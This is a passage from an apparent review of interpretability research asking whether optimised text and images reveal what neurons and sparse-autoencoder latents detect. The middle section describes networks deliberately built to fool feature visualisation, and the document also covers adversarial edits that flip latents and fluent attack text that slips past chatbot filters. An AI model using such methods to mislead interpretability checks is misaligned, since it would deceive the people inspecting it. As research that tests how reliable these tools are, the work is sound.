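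When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned to keep the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the network became more vulnerable as more classes shared the same space. When the researchers kept one class at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes used only the features that overlapped and did not change that class's inputs.

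They also used the overlaps to predict which alteration would work best, then compared the prediction with the alteration that a gradient-guided search found. The cosine between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the network is linear, so the gradient that the search follows has nearly the same formula as the prediction. The experiments that removed the overlaps are more convincing, because they changed the supposed cause and the effect went away.

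In image classifiers, the results depended on how tightly the network was compressed. Stevinson and colleagues used the weights of the final layer to predict how an attack that turns a truck into a car would affect other classes, such as horse and ship. They then measured how far the altered pixels pushed towards each of those classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional version was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy against 89.3% for the ten-dimensional version. A narrow layer was not essential, since the correlation was 0.79 when the researchers instead penalised large weights heavily during training, which led the network to use only about six dimensions.

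The figure of 0.16 comes from successful attacks, so attacks can work even when overlaps between classes explain little about them. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim only that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Their final-layer measurements also cannot rule out interference in earlier layers.

Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study ResNet18, an image classifier. At its last stage, unaltered images activated an average of 126 SAE latents, images altered by a weaker, single-step attack activated 128, and images altered by a strong attack activated 351. The increase under the strong attack is what one would expect if the attack worked by combining many features, but an SAE trained on ordinary images might also need more latents to represent any unusual input.

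In toy networks, Gorton and Lewis showed that more superposition generally made networks easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They suggest that ordinary training keeps interference low on average over the data the network sees, whereas adversarial training keeps it low in the worst case. This would explain why Engstrom and colleagues got recognisable pictures from adversarially trained networks without constraining the search, because there was less interference for the search to use. Gorton and Lewis had no way to vary superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could not show that it causes adversarial examples there.

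### Shared exploits and related features

Stevinson and colleagues found that interference can cause alterations that fool one network to also fool another trained separately. Such transfer was part of the evidence for the feature reading because it suggests that the networks have learned the same patterns. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts and tested whether attacks on one worked on the other. When the input features were independent, the networks arranged their feature directions differently and 5% of attacks transferred. The share rose to 33% when the features came in correlated pairs, and to 98% when correlations linked all the features and both networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement. A string may therefore activate corresponding features in two language models because training on similar text gave both models the same overlaps between features.

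This explanation is harder to apply to the classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues trained on altered, mislabelled photographs, which could still recognise ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. But if an alteration towards "cat" consisted of features unrelated to cats, a classifier trained on it should learn to call the wrong things cats. Their explanation seems to work only if many of the interfering features are related to the target.

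There is some evidence that overlapping features are related. In the classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained, the direction for "cat" was closer to "dog" than to less similar classes, and the pattern of overlaps was much the same across training runs. This weakens the exploit reading, because a string that works through related features may still give a reader a rough idea of the feature's subject. The example of the twenty features depends on those features being unrelated.

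A defender of the feature reading might also point out that interference is a real activation. If a later layer reads the direction v, it receives 8 in either case, and the model may behave as if the concept were present. Interference therefore belongs in a full account of the feature's response and effects. But this does not help someone who has only the string and wants to know what the feature detects in natural text, because the tokens would point to twenty other features.

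### Changing one token

The closest evidence for language models concerns small edits to ordinary text. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-guided search to change a single token in a short text, and measured how much the set of most active SAE latents changed. They tested two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B.

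Changing one token often altered the set of top latents substantially. When the aim was to disrupt the set, only about 20% to 30% of the original text's top latents remained. When the aim was to imitate an unrelated text, the search could nearly double the number of top latents the two texts shared. It could also switch individual latents on or off in more than 60% of cases, and in about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. It consistently failed to activate the latents with the lowest initial activation, probably because many of them never fire on anything.

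Most of this change seems to occur in how the sparse autoencoder encodes the model's activations. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers directly on those activations to recognise broad properties, such as whether a text was harmful or had a positive tone. After the edits, the share of texts in which these classifiers missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by much less.

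Ordinary edits had a smaller effect. Replacing a word with a synonym changed about 30% of the top latents but did not switch any of the selected latents on or off. This fits the exploit reading, on which a search finds responses that normal variation in language does not produce. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because a token chosen by a search, unlike a synonym, need not keep the meaning. If the new token introduced the concept that a latent detects, the latent fired correctly. The classifiers would not detect this change, since a text can mention a new subject and still be harmful or positive. Swapping in random words would have been a more informative comparison.

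Li and colleagues also set a low bar for success, counting a latent as switched on if its activation was above zero. Weak activations are often hard to interpret even in natural text, as the Arabic-script latent showed. Their results are therefore good evidence against reading much into a latent merely being active, but weaker evidence about strings that drive a latent far above its usual range.

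### What a maximum leaves open

The mathematical argument concerns the inference from an input where a function f is high to how f behaves in general, and it does not depend on superposition. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ask when this inference is guaranteed to work. They imagine someone who knows exactly where f is lowest and highest, and its values at those two points, and must predict f at other inputs.

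Suppose f depends on one number x between 0 and 1, with a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 10 at x = 1. One function that fits stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 10. Another climbs steadily to 10 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 the first function is 0 and the second is 10, so a prediction of 5 is off by 5 for both, and any other prediction is off by more than 5 for one of them.

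Their first theorem generalises this. Always guessing the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum gives an error of at most half the range, and for neural networks no method of prediction can guarantee anything better. For any function, there is another with the same extremes on which any given method is wrong by at least half the range. By the second theorem, no method is guaranteed even to tell whether the function's value at a new input is closer to its maximum or its minimum. Both results still hold if the function never decreases as its inputs increase. If it is convex (bowl-shaped), the guaranteed error might fall to a quarter of the range, but no lower. Of the kinds of function they considered, the extremes fully determine only constants and straight lines in one variable.

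The same problem is easy to construct for text. Imagine two features, P and Q, with these activations:

| Text | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| `ledger overdue )) invoice unpaid` | 12 | 12 |
| A letter about an unpaid bill | 7 | 7 |
| "14 March 1987" and other dates | 0 | 7 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

A perfect search returns the first string for both features, and a reader would conclude that both detect unpaid bills. That is right for P, but if dates are a hundred times as common as unpaid bills, 99% of the natural text that activates Q is dates. The string correctly shows what activates Q most, but it is a very poor guide to what Q usually responds to.

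In practice researchers run the search many times, and some runs might stop at a date instead of continuing to the maximum. They also look at dataset examples. Geirhos and colleagues reply that simple functions can share five or ten of their best inputs and still behave very differently, and that the theorems also apply to the strongest dataset examples. They are right, but the second point means that the theorems give no reason to prefer dataset examples to optimised text. If Q's activation on dates were 5 instead of 7, its strongest dataset examples could all be letters about bills.

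A random sample of all the natural text that activates Q would reveal the dates, whatever kind of function Q is, because the sample is drawn from the same text the question is about. Optimised strings do not provide this assurance, however many are generated.

The main reply to the theorems is that they describe the worst case. They prove that a misleading function exists for any visualisation, but don't show how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but say that estimating how often this happens would require solving large open problems about what training produces. They also accept that people who see visualisations can sometimes predict a unit's response to photographs better than chance, but argue that nobody can know in advance which units this will work for. The reply therefore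 holds. The theorems rule out a guarantee, but experiments are needed to determine how reliable optimised inputs are in trained networks.

### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues also built real networks whose visualisations are completely misleading. Their first method, which they call a fooling circuit, starts from two output units in Inception-V1, an image classifier. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. They add a detector E that outputs 1 if the image is a photograph and 0 if it comes from feature visualisation, and combine the three as follows:

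B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation of D or F. When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero, C equals F, and the new unit A responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero, B equals D, and the search produces a picture of a doughnut. The search never moves towards feathers because its images look artificial from the initial noise onwards.

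The researchers applied this method to every unit in the last layer. They could replace each unit's visualisation with another unit's, or with the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, and the loss came from errors by the detector, which was right 99.5% of the time.

The second method needs no detector and works because visualisations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added "silent units" to a different network, ResNet-50. These units output zero until the activation exceeds the range of natural images, and above that level they determine where the search goes. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

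An activation ratio above 1 is a sign that the search works well, but the scanned corpus doesn't constrain what the feature does at activations that high. A unit that stayed silent up to the corpus maximum would leave every dataset example unchanged and could still entirely determine the optimised text.

One objection is that somebody had to build these circuits on purpose. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario may rarely be plausible and that a known method of fooling would be easy to detect. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) shows that further training alone can change visualisations, without altering the network's architecture, but that manipulation was also deliberate. Both results are therefore weak evidence about how often visualisations are misleading in ordinary networks.

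Part of the argument still stands, because Geirhos and colleagues built only part of what made the deception work. Visualisations of the unmodified network were already easy to tell from photographs, and they activated its units more strongly than photographs did. The researchers also found that an unmodified network processes the two differently through most of its layers. They added a misleading response that the search could find among inputs unlike photographs. Interference can produce such a response without anyone intending it.

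Adversarial training narrows the gap between visualisations and photographs but does not close it. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, some photographs activated units slightly more than the visualisations did. However, the original detector built by Geirhos and colleagues still distinguished visualisations from photographs 99.2% of the time. They could also still make the visualisations in a layer nearly identical while reducing accuracy by 0.14 percentage points, so recognisable visualisations do not protect against deliberate manipulation.

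### How well trained features behave

A trained feature is far from an arbitrary function, so it could be much better behaved than the theorems assume. Geirhos and colleagues found some evidence that features differ in how well behaved they are. For 84 units in Inception-V1, they started from photographs that activated the unit strongly and measured how sharply the search changed direction as it increased the activation further. People found units easier to interpret when the first steps of the search were straighter, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle of these turns and the interpretability score. Neither the straightness of the later steps nor that of the whole path showed such a relationship. The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary.

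The Pythia-12B neuron that responds to "for example" (L10.N5) is a good test of the exploit reading in language models. If combining unrelated features were the easiest way to activate it strongly, searches from random starts should have produced mostly unrelated strings. A high score alone would not be impressive, because EPO can also raise alignment with random directions. But nearly all the strong triggers it found for this neuron had to do with examples, which the exploit reading does not explain well.

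Interference may explain what the searches added afterwards. The highest-scoring texts for this neuron, like those for the output token "dog", combine a recognisable word or phrase with unreadable text. A search could produce such text by first finding the concept, which offers the largest gain, and then adding unrelated tokens that raise the score through interference. The string would then contain both real evidence and an exploit. Nobody has measured how much of the score in these two cases comes from interference, and the odd tokens could instead be triggers that people do not recognise.

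Even this division is impossible for neuron L3.N1000, whose triggers fitted no single description. The neuron might detect several things, or it might detect one thing and respond to the other tokens only because of interference. Interference and the theorems both allow for strings like these, and we cannot tell from the strings which explanation is right.

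## The case for accepting only fluent text

An unconstrained search often finds strings unlike anything people write, but a corpus may lack the text that would show what a feature responds to. On a middle view, researchers should therefore keep optimising, but restrict the search to text that resembles language and interpret only what they find there.

The main reason to accept only fluent text is that training does little to correct interference on text unlike the training data. A strong activation on fluent text is therefore more likely to arise the same way as one on natural text. Fluent text is also more useful to a person, who can read it, guess what the feature detects and look for similar passages in a corpus. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (*ContextBench*, 2025) also expect fluent text to reveal more about a model's mechanisms and to generalise better, but they don't test this.

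Accepting only fluent text works only if the fluency constraint excludes exploits without adding content. Vision researchers were the first to struggle with added content.

### Keeping images close to photographs

*Feature Visualization* arranges methods on a spectrum by how strongly they constrain the image. With no constraint, the search produces adversarial examples. With the strongest possible constraint, it can only choose among photographs already in the dataset.

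Three main families of constraint lie in between. Frequency penalties discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes fine noise but also weakens real edges. Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep raising the activation. Learned priors are models of what real images look like.

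Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used as a learned prior a generator, which is a network trained to turn a list of numbers into a realistic image. They searched over the numbers instead of the pixels, so they could reach only images the generator could produce. Many of the results look almost like photographs.

But some of what the picture shows may come from the generator. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) gives this as its reason for using minimal priors, and Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) raise the same objection in *VITAL*. They describe the 2023 method, MACO, as fixing the amount of each spatial frequency to that of a typical image and optimising only the phase, which determines where the patterns fall.

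Nguyen and colleagues make a causal argument for optimisation, which is that if an image optimised for a lawn-mower neuron contains grass, the neuron probably responds to grass. This argument is weaker when the image comes from a generator trained on photographs, which may have learned to draw grass around lawn mowers. The grass could then appear whether or not it raises the activation.

They did test how much their generator contributed. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered images were cut into quarters and rearranged for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator, the altered classes produced pictures of cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out detail, while the pictures for ordinary classes often looked normal. So the generator did not impose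 realistic layout, colour and sharpness on everything. The test doesn't settle the question about grass, because that question concerns objects that appear together in the training images of both networks. A classifier trained on images of lawn mowers without grass would be a better test.

Görgün and colleagues do without a generator by no longer maximising activation. They choose reference images, such as the image patches most relevant to a neuron, and adjust a new image until its activations in several layers match the distribution of the references' activations. This alone would also reproduce background that merely accompanies the feature, so they weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron. The method produces clearer pictures, but its references come from the dataset, so it is probably less able to find what the dataset lacks, which was a main reason for optimising.

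### What fluency costs

EPO's fluency penalty similarly uses a language model as a learned prior for text. Each text on EPO's trade-off curve has the highest activation that the search found among texts of equal or lower perplexity.

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons in Pythia-12B. The curves differ considerably:

| Neuron | Best activation with perplexity below 100 | Best activation with perplexity below 400 | Highest activation | Perplexity at the highest activation |
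|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2.N0 | 2.59 | 3.93 | 6.71 | 156,520 |
| L7.N1 | 0.22 | 2.54 | 3.41 | 3,100 |
| L12.N2 | 4.95 | 5.11 | 6.78 | 14,559 |
| L17.N3 | 3.03 | 3.18 | 3.62 | 7,854 |
| L22.N4 | 2.60 | 4.84 | 5.41 | 1,666 |
| L27.N5 | 3.02 | 3.30 | 4.59 | 1,559 |

When perplexity was kept below 400, roughly the upper limit of the ordinary range, the search still reached between 59% and 89% of the highest activation. This supports the middle position, because an interpreter who ignores the least fluent strings loses only part of the activation. However, lowering the limit to 100 leaves L7.N1 with about 6% of its highest activation, though it hardly affects L17.N3.

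Comparing texts along a curve can also show whether they support the same interpretation. For L12.N2, the same few words appear in every text. For L2.N0, the best text with perplexity below 100 is "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap", while the highest-scoring text overall is "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent". These two texts have almost nothing in common, so a reader's interpretation would depend on which one they saw. If a pattern appears at every level of fluency and in separate runs, it is unlikely to come only from the penalty or only from an exploit.

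Text that a language model finds probable may still make little sense to a person. For example, "Wendel Code and SA 24-9:9 limited a" has a perplexity of 378, which is within the ordinary range. Thompson and colleagues found that measuring fluency with a larger model made the results easier to understand. But a better model may also determine more of the words, which is the same problem as with the image generator.

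Fluency also doesn't show that a feature has a meaning. Thompson and colleagues could get text about as fluent as the Pile even for random directions, by accepting an alignment three standard deviations below the maximum. The standard deviation here is that of alignment across random strings.

### First attempts on SAE latents

In 2024, researchers applied a modified version of EPO to SAE latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. The optimised texts mostly resembled the latents' dataset examples. The first GPT-2 latent they tried fires on text about legalising things, and the search found a mostly readable text that activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus of about 3 million tokens. But that corpus is less than a hundredth the size of the one Thompson and colleagues scanned for L10.N5.

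The dataset examples and automatic label for one latent in Gemma had suggested that it detects statements that something is prohibited. The optimised texts were more about meetings, and the researchers concluded that their first interpretation seemed to be wrong. Supporters of the middle position hope for results like this, in which the text is readable enough to suggest a specific alternative. But "meetings" is only an impression from a few strings, and it would need to be confirmed with natural passages.

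Another latent seemed to detect tokens that occur several times in a text. One of its strongest optimised texts included "shenan", the beginning of "shenanigans", although this token was not repeated. The researchers thought the search had probably picked it because the latent's direction strongly raises the model's output score for that token, not because the latent detects it. Their choice of objective may have contributed, because they maximised the dot product of the model's activations with the direction dᵢ, which can differ from the latent's own activation fᵢ(x).

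The penalty also introduced misleading tokens. Gemma gave a high probability to fragments such as "increa" and "secon" at the start of a text, so many optimised texts began with them. The researchers prevented this by putting the marker that opens a user's turn in front of each text. A latent for warnings about explicit material seemed to depend only on the last few tokens. A heavier penalty would make the earlier tokens more natural, but the researchers did not find those tokens much help in interpreting the latent. Someone who saw only the finished text could easily mistake them for part of the pattern.

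The researchers also pointed out that maximising fluency differs from sampling text to which a model assigns high probability. The most probable text can be very atypical. For example, a phrase repeated many times is easy to predict, so it has low perplexity even though people rarely write that way. Fluent optimised texts are therefore not a representative sample of natural text.

### ContextBench

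Graham and colleagues built a larger test with 205 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose latents that differ in how often they fire, how many different tokens trigger them, and whether they fire on single tokens or throughout a passage. Their main comparison includes only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes most repetitive text, and the upper limit excludes the worst gibberish.

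EPO was tested along with two variants that use another language model to rewrite the text. In EPO-Assist, OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the current texts every 50 rounds and proposes new ones. In EPO-Inpainting, every 15 rounds, the program keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation, along with some random ones, and a model called LLaDA fills in the rest. Both variants can change several tokens at once, which helps when any single change would make the text worse.

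Within the fluency range, EPO beat the strongest dataset examples on 95.1% of latents, EPO-Assist on 94.9% and EPO-Inpainting on 96.9%. A breakdown of only the 102 Gemma latents shows nearly the same win rates, so these figures probably describe that half of the benchmark. GPT-4o alone, given the dataset examples and an automatic label, beat the strongest dataset example on only 17.3% of latents. The search can evidently find triggers that a capable language model would not infer from the examples or the label.

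Two cases show how this can improve an interpretation. The dataset examples for one latent suggested that it fires mainly on recent celebrities, but the search found texts mentioning famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. Another latent fires mostly on the number "1" but had a misleading label on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes dataset examples and automatic descriptions of latents. The search produced texts that activated this latent strongly, while GPT-4o followed the label and failed to do so. Both corrections are easy to check against natural text, but the two cases were selected and do not show how often labels are wrong.

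The 95% result is weaker evidence for restricting the search to fluent text than it appears, because the range is generous. A cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100, whereas Thompson and colleagues set a limit of about 400. The string `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The` has a cross-entropy of 8.8 and would qualify, although values from different models and text lengths are not strictly comparable. Graham and colleagues had five people rate 80 sentences from another of the benchmark's tasks, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with fluency as measured by cross-entropy. This shows that text with a lower cross-entropy reads better, but not that text with a cross-entropy just under 9 reads well.

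Graham and colleagues divide each activation by the maximum among the latent's corpus examples, so no dataset example should score above 1, yet one scores 35.38. The discrepancy should not change which method scores highest on a given latent, since every method's activation is divided by the same number. But it makes the average scores, such as 3.11 for EPO, hard to interpret as activation ratios.

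Using models to rewrite the text brings back the worry about learned priors. GPT-4o is instructed to look for common patterns and try different hypotheses about what triggers the latent, so a fluent text may partly reflect GPT-4o's guess. The search limits this problem by measuring the activation of every proposal, but a proposal can survive because of one word that activates the latent, while the rest of the text suggests a plausible explanation that the activation doesn't support. Replacing each word in turn, as Thompson and colleagues did for several neurons, would show which parts matter.

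### Shortcuts and artefacts

A search can raise its score in ways the researcher did not intend. Graham and colleagues argue that some of these shortcuts are informative. If a latent that supposedly represents a concept responds strongly to a certain word regardless of the word's meaning, a text that exploits this reveals something true about the latent. They contrast these shortcuts with artefacts that give no insight into how the text produces the response.

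Their clearest examples come from a task in which the program rewrites one sentence of a story to change the word the model predicts next. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the target word was "rash", in the sense of hasty. EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which makes "rash" more likely, but in the sense of a skin condition. In another story, adding "however" to a sentence about new locks and an alarm changed the likely next word from "secure" to "vulnerable". EPO also inserted the target word itself in 8 of 20 stories the researchers examined.

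The shingles sentence is nonsense, but anyone can see why it works. A sentence with the target word inserted may be perfectly fluent and reveal almost nothing. A limit on cross-entropy therefore tests only whether text is fluent, not whether it is informative. Graham and colleagues use the limit to discourage artefacts but rely on manual inspection to tell artefacts from informative shortcuts.

Manual inspection is also biased, because an inspector can call a shortcut informative only after recognising the pattern behind it. If a model has learned a real pattern that people don't notice, as the image classifiers trained on altered photographs had, the inspector will probably call the string an artefact. The middle position therefore misses some real patterns but produces fewer false interpretations. This trade-off is reasonable for suggesting hypotheses, but less so for giving a complete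 account of the feature.

### Evidence that the penalty does not help

Cardoso and colleagues, who developed ADAPT, make the best case against requiring fluency. They point out that people who attack chatbots want fluent text partly because it gets past filters that block improbable text, a reason that doesn't apply to interpretation. They also argue that a search aimed at a latent specifies exactly which internal quantity to raise, whereas an attack on a chatbot's behaviour can succeed through many mechanisms. This second argument is less convincing, because specifying the latent does not specify how the text activates it, and the text could do so through interference from unrelated features.

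Their benchmark compares ADAPT with three other methods on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. The other methods are EPO, GCG (the gradient-guided search that EPO extends, which has no fluency penalty), and BEAST, which builds texts from the model's likely continuations without using gradients. ADAPT reached a higher activation than EPO on 78.6% of latents and than BEAST on 84.0%. GCG reached a higher activation than EPO on 63.2%.

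The last figure seems to count against the penalty, but Cardoso and colleagues mention another explanation, which is that GCG optimised six texts independently while much of EPO's search went into variants of a single text. Graham and colleagues did nearly the opposite, giving EPO eight texts and GCG one, and EPO achieved higher activations on average even when texts of any fluency counted. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the penalty.

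For a cleaner test, Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG and changed only its weight. They used 50 latents from the last three of the six layers, favouring those that were hard to activate with GCG. Higher weights reduced activation across the whole set, whereas a moderate weight might have increased it if the penalty had helped the search avoid getting stuck on gibberish.

To test whether the penalty makes the text more interpretable, they asked three people to rate texts for 60 latents, the same 50 plus 10 for which the activation ratio exceeded 1. For each latent, the raters saw one text from GCG, one from GCG with a penalty of λ = 1, and one from ADAPT, in random order. The raters scored each text from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement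 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

For GCG without a penalty, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645, and the vast majority of texts that exceeded the dataset maximum were interpretable. Adding the penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. These results are a serious problem for the middle position, because if texts that exceed the dataset maximum were mostly exploits, the raters should have found little connection between them and the latent's usual triggers.

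### What the ratings leave open

Before judging the text, each rater saw an explanation of the latent, written by Cardoso and colleagues, and the latent's strongest dataset examples. One rater was also an author. This information helps a reader pick out the token that matters, which the string alone does not show. The scale is meant to allow for this by reserving a rating of 3 for patterns that are understandable only with the explanation, but it is hard to judge how obvious a pattern would have been without it. The ratings are therefore good evidence that the strings contain something related to the latent, but weaker evidence that a person could discover the latent's meaning from them. Asking people to describe the latent from the string alone would test this directly.

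The correlation is also across different latents. A latent that fires on one common word may be easy to activate and easy to recognise, while a latent that depends on the structure of a long passage may be neither. That alone would produce a positive correlation, even if activating any single latent more strongly made its text harder to interpret. Higher activation can come with less readable text, as it did for the output token "dog", where the highest-scoring texts were the least readable. The choice of latents may also have strengthened the correlation, because adding 10 successful cases to a set weighted towards hard ones widens the range of activations. Rating several texts for each latent, taken from different points on its trade-off curve, would be more informative.

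The search was also short. GCG ran for 50 rounds on 10-token texts and tested at most 9,600 variants per latent, compared with 76,800 in a standard EPO run. If a search usually finds the concept first and adds unrelated tokens later, a short search will often stop before exploits accumulate. Ten tokens also leave less room for exploits than the 36 that Graham and colleagues used. Many of the latents were hard, so the low ratings may mostly reflect searches that failed to find the pattern. Such failures provide little evidence about searches that go far beyond the dataset maximum.

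The comparison with the penalty is also limited, because λ is in units of activation and latents in later layers of Gemma 2 2B tend to have much higher activations than those in earlier ones. For a latent that reaches 100, a penalty of λ = 1 would hardly matter, because a gain of a few per cent in activation would outweigh a large loss of fluency. A light penalty did not make text more interpretable, but the raters judged no text produced with a heavier fixed penalty, which might have made it more or less interpretable.

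ADAPT received significantly higher ratings than both versions of GCG. Cardoso and colleagues take this as evidence that maximising activation finds meaningful patterns. But ADAPT favours text to which the model assigns high probability, in its starting texts and in half of its later token swaps, and it applies a fluency penalty that increases during the search. Its higher ratings are therefore also consistent with a version of the middle position, in which these choices keep the search near natural text.

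The result does not extend to every neuron or direction. EPO also exceeded the corpus maximum for L3.N1000, whose triggers did not fit a single description, and for random directions. An activation ratio above 1 may be a better sign of meaning for SAE latents because their training favours directions that activate rarely and, ideally, for one reason. Cardoso and colleagues studied only SAE latents, in a single model family.

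In vision, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable the image was, which suggests caution about the correlation found for text. The two results do not contradict each other, because the generator in the vision study kept most images fairly realistic, which may have left less variation to explain. But the relationship can depend on the constraint, and nobody has yet measured it for language models using long searches and several penalty strengths on the same latents.

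## Does the model process optimised input as it processes natural input?

Two inputs can give a feature the same activation by different routes, meaning that different units in earlier layers are responsible. Activation, fluency and human ratings do not show which route an optimised string takes. If natural text never takes that route, understanding why the string activates the feature may not explain why natural text does. The fooling circuit is an extreme case, because it sends photographs and visualisations through separate parts of the network. Researchers have looked for milder cases in networks that nobody has tampered with.

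### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the image classifier Inception-V1 processes visualisations as it processes photographs. They reasoned that a good visualisation of the "cat" unit should show things like paws, and should therefore activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. They studied units in the last layer because each stands for a known class. They made ten visualisations for each of ten random classes and compared the activations with those for photographs, layer by layer. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high when the same units are among the most active for both images.

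They then scaled the result:

s = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, r_same between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff between photographs of different classes. The score is 1 when visualisations correlate with photographs of their class as strongly as those photographs correlate with one another, and 0 when they correlate no more strongly than photographs of other classes do.

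The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. It rose in the last third, but some rise is unavoidable when the search maximises a unit in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers can still come from different paths. They would accept differences in the layers that respond to edges and textures, but the low scores continued into layers that other researchers describe as responding to parts of objects.

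Visualisations look unlike anything in the training data, so they might score badly just because they are unfamiliar. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues used photographs of objects that belong to none of the network's classes. In all but the last few layers, two such photographs of the same kind of object had more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph of its class. Unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the visualisations' low scores, unless they are much further from the training data than these photographs are.

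The score may be too harsh on visualisations that leave out the background. Two photographs of aeroplanes resemble each other partly because both usually contain sky, so a visualisation that left out the sky, as optimisation is meant to do, would score lower. But this can hardly explain scores near 0, because an accurate picture of an aeroplane would still activate the units that respond to wings.

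An object's surroundings can also make the score too high. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds only to grass, in a network trained on photographs where cows always appear on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, but someone could wrongly conclude from it that the unit detects cows. They therefore treat passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualisation.

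Optimised images do not always fail. The method in *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximises

f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h gives the activations in an earlier layer, and λ sets how strongly the search must keep them close to those of the photograph. With a suitable λ, the resulting images had activations closer on average to those of photographs of the class than the photographs had to one another. When λ was zero, the activations moved away from those of photographs and towards those of ordinary visualisations. The unusual route therefore seems to come from the freedom of the search, and is not inevitable in optimisation.

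However, the penalty favours natural activations in earlier layers, so it partly produces the result that the check then measures. The same would be true of Görgün and colleagues' method, which directly matches activations in several layers. Natural activations in earlier layers also do not guarantee a correct explanation. When the search started from a photograph of an iguana and maximised the "school bus" unit, it added features of a school bus, even though the original photograph had strongly inhibited that unit.

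A text search could use a similar penalty to keep the activations in earlier layers close to those of a natural passage. EPO's fluency penalty does not do this, because it depends only on how probable the tokens are.

### Evidence from language models

In an early study, *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared prompts written by people with prompts optimised by gradient-guided search. They tested two fairly small language models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, on recalling facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. One optimised prompt was the place's name followed by `Antarctica = sequelsStationrough`. In OPT-1.3b, the optimised prompts produced the right answer 46.1% of the time, compared with 28.8% for those written by people. A third kind of prompt, made of vectors that matched no token, reached 58.0%.

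The researchers then compared which feed-forward units were active for different prompts. They counted a unit as active for a prompt if its value was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects they inserted into it, such as the names of places. The overlap between two prompts was the number of units active for both, as a percentage of the units active for either. Average overlap was between 33% and 66% for prompts of the same kind, but between 13% and 26% for prompts of different kinds.

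This gap probably overstates the difference between natural and optimised text. The human prompts for each task were paraphrases of one another, so they often shared words. The lower range also includes comparisons with the vector prompts, which no text could produce. Overlap between kinds of prompt tended to be higher in the larger model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The overlap in active units also hardly predicted whether an optimised prompt would give the same answer as a human prompt. The correlation was 0.01 in OPT-350m and 0.13 in the larger model. Between pairs of human prompts in OPT-350m, it was 0.66.

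Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models process only human prompts as language, because the units typical of optimised text in OPT-350m responded to code and symbols. But only four units in each model met their criteria for being typical of optimised text, and in OPT-1.3b those four also responded to many ordinary words. Their test on untrained models is more informative. When they ran the text search on randomly initialised copies of OPT-1.3b, it almost always found prompts with 0% accuracy. Optimised prompts therefore depend on something the model has learned, though not necessarily the relevant fact, because training also determines which feature directions overlap.

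Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, plus a small one that they trained themselves. For each natural prompt, they searched for another that gave similar probabilities to the model's continuations. For a request to construct a web address for a book recommendation website, the search on Pythia-1.4B returned `onas books auored A gateway URL:** EzAzureongeOm orn Yorker OKnote?).`

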